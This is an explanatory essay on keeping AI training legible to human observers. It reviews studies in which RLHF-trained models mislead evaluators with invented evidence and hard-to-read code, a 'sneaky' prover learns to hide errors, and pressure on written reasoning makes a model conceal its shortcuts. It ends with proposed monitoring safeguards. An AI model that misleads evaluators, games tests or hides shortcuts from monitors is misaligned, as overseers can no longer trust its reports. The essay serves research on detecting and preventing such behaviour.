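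One model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and another wrote computer programs. For the stories, the researchers tried a specialised reward model, which had learned from judgements of similar arguments, and a general one, which had learned from people's preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had relied on simple tests of their own. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to check each answer, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to check each program. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after training.

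| | Stories, specialised reward | Stories, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs hardly became more correct. With the specialised reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so carelessness doesn't explain this.

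The trained story model invented more persuasive evidence and argued consistently for wrong answers, whereas the earlier version had sometimes contradicted itself. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so evaluators gave up reading it and relied on a few tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the official ones. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 per cent, and its clear code made the mistake easy to find.

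Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious faults in this experiment, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and detail in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. The training system cut each story to 482 tokens, although the stories averaged about 5,000, so the model usually couldn't know the answer. The reward models never saw the stories. Chandna and colleagues gave the full stories to both, switched to a model that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. With the general reward, accuracy then rose as the reward rose. When they shortened the stories again, accuracy was much lower but still didn't fall as the reward rose, so the new model or the added reasoning must also have contributed to the different result.

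Chandna and colleagues reran only this one setting, and without human evaluators. The system also cut off about 30 per cent of the programming problems, but they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect in the programming tests. In their reply, the original researchers argue that cutting texts short is common in practice, and that people with limited time can't check long articles either.

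The error rates are therefore good evidence that a model can learn to mislead people, but poor evidence of how often ordinary training has this effect. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them. Designers can still learn from the faulty setup, because a reward model that has never seen the story is in much the same position as an owner who comes home and praises the robot's report without looking at the room. Both can judge only how the account sounds. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, and those misled people far less often.

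### A game that rewards checkable solutions

Text can become unreadable even when the reward ignores appearances. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large language model on school maths problems and at first rewarded only correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways within one solution, and late in training its text was largely unintelligible. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors checking such solutions as checking less optimised ones.

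The researchers then tried to train for legibility, by which they mean how easily someone can check a solution. They used a game between a large model, the prover, which writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, which scores how convincing they are. The prover plays two roles, depending on its instructions. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns reward for wrong solutions that do so. Each round has three steps:

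1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, including sneaky ones from earlier rounds.
2. The prover starts again from its original weights and learns to convince the new verifier in both roles.
3. The researchers add the prover's latest solutions to the examples for the next verifier.

OpenAI's summary shows how the sneaky solutions change. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. A sneaky solution from the first round correctly finds that Shawna is 9 but then gives five times 9 as 36. One from the third round multiplies Aliya's age by five instead of three and gets all its arithmetic right.

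The reward compares each solution's score with the average for the same problem. Four solutions might earn the following:

| Solution | Score above or below average | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Correct | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong | −2 | −1 | −1 |

When the prover plays the helpful role, a correct but unconvincing solution gets a lower reward than a wrong but slightly convincing one. Kirchner and colleagues chose this rule because it made training work better, but it can discourage the prover from giving correct answers that are hard to follow.

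In the main human test, 75 people made 15,983 judgements, with 45 seconds for each solution. They judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly over the rounds. By the end, they did as well as with solutions the model wrote before the training, when its style was close to that of human-written maths. But the prover gained only about half as much accuracy as it did from training on correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give its final accuracy as 60 per cent, compared with 80 per cent from training on correctness alone.

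People also seemed to get worse at spotting the sneaky solutions. This result comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it. Still, a single model plays both roles, so a designer who trains it this way to explain clearly may also be training it to hide mistakes well.

The method needs the check on correctness. In a version that rewarded only convincing the verifier, the prover's accuracy eventually fell below 20 per cent in each round, and the pilot found no significant improvement in human judgement. A very small verifier led to rambling nonsense, while one as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that were hard to read.

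Even a solution that people can fully check may not describe how the model reached its answer, which is why Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from explainability. If the cleaning robot reports "The patch by the sofa is clean", its owner can check by looking, but if it reports "I went round the sofa because I remembered the vase", the owner can't tell from the room whether that was the robot's reason.

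### Separating the solver from the explainer

Kirchner and colleagues suggested leaving the model's reasoning alone and training a second model to turn it into readable text. Kim and Lee built such a system. They trained a solver only for correctness, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier, with a penalty for changing the final answer. The solver got 57.0 per cent of test problems right, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9 per cent. Their version of the original game reached only 22.3 per cent, though they note that its prover could not reason before writing its solution, which may account for part of the gap.

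Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it keeps the solver's final answer, as 99.8 per cent did. That isn't enough for a display, because a translator could keep the answer while replacing all of the solver's reasoning. Kim and Lee also didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that each step of a text can look sound while the whole skips reasoning that only a strong model could fill in.

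Another approach lets the verifier question the prover before accepting its answer. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the guarantee that such questioning can offer:

chance of accepting a false claim ≤ qᵀ

Here q is the chance that an observer misses an error in one round of questions, and T is the number of rounds. If the observer misses half of the errors in each round, a false claim goes undetected through five rounds at most 3 per cent of the time. If the observer misses nine out of ten, the limit is 59 per cent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that an earlier guarantee of this kind assumed independent rounds and an ideal verifier, whereas real people may misjudge even a prescribed check. For example, an owner who misunderstands the robot's map is likely to misread it in every round.

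### When training acts on the reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect of training an AI model's written reasoning directly. Google analysed an existing training run for signs of shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning over the run, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

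Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was fading. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, but mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning.

The same thing could happen with a robot that reports its accidents. Suppose a cleaning robot loses 1 point for breaking a vase and another for reporting it. An honest robot loses 2 points per vase and a silent one loses 1, so training favours silence. The owner should penalise only the breakage. This works only if the owner can detect broken vases in some other way, such as with a camera, because otherwise the robot would still lose points only when it reports a breakage.

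### Four safeguards and their limits

These cases suggest four safeguards, although none of the experiments tested them on laypeople watching an agent learn.

The designer should leave both the display and people's ratings of it out of the reward. This is difficult when a person supplies the rewards, because the display is supposed to influence how that person teaches. One compromise is to show the display while the teacher chooses the next lesson and hide it while they rate the result. Even then, a designer who discards every version of the agent whose display worries people is selecting for reassuring displays, although the reward doesn't depend on them.

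Where possible, designers should also generate the display from the learning update, using a fixed program that the agent can't change. Fixed sentence templates are safer for this than a language model trained on people's ratings. But as the two exits show, an agent can still affect the display through the experiences it seeks. The display may also show too little. For instance, the size of a change to a language model's weights doesn't reveal what the model has learned, so observers will still need text.

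Comparing the display with later behaviour can expose distortions that the first two safeguards miss. The designer saves what the display shows at each checkpoint, such as "avoids the vase by the door", then tests that checkpoint in many runs. For written reasoning, the designer can borrow a task from *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026), in which readers see reasoning that stops before the answer and predict where it is heading. If the gap between the display and the behaviour widens from one checkpoint to the next, training may be changing the two separately.

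Rare concealment is hard to catch this way. If an agent takes a shortcut in 1 per cent of runs and doesn't mention 36.4 per cent of those shortcuts, the designer needs about 820 runs for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one hidden case. Someone then has to recognise it without help from the agent's account. Automatic detectors may not help either. Wen and colleagues tried to detect deception from a model's internal activity. Their method had been almost perfect at detecting deliberately planted flaws, but it did little better than guessing on models that had learned to mislead through RLHF.

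Finally, the designer can show the display to a separate panel at each checkpoint, ask them questions about what the agent can do, and keep their answers out of the agent's reward. The questions need correct answers, because asking only whether the panel approves would again measure appearances. Wen and colleagues' trained models misled evaluators who had played no part in the training, so the panel should also see failed runs. The designer can then measure how often people mistake them for successes. If the designer keeps adjusting the agent until the panel's results improve, the panel is no longer independent, and later checks need new people.

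### Whether to train for legibility at all

The strongest reason to train for legibility is that an agent can become harder to follow without it. Kirchner and colleagues' model became unintelligible when they rewarded only correctness, while their game kept its solutions readable to both people and the small verifier. But Google's run shows that pressure on a model's reasoning can hide the behaviour observers most need to see. Kirchner and colleagues themselves warn that such pressure might limit performance and encourage a model to conceal its intentions.

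The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the outcome depends on whether the trainer can check the display against the facts. In the maths game, the researchers knew the correct answers, and the sneaky role kept exposing ways to fool the verifier. In Google's run, training put pressure on the reasoning itself, so the model could leave its shortcuts unmentioned.

Training for legibility is reasonable when the designer can check what the system shows against the facts. The designer can reward a robot for moving in ways that make its true goal obvious, or for correctly reporting which patches it has cleaned. The robot can also learn to state its confidence, if the reward depends on how well that confidence matches its success rate. There is usually no independent record against which to check a model's reasoning about its own choices, so the designer should not base rewards on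 that text. The designer should keep it for experts to inspect and give laypeople a separate translation. If nobody can check the translation either, it is better to show the owner only what the robot did.
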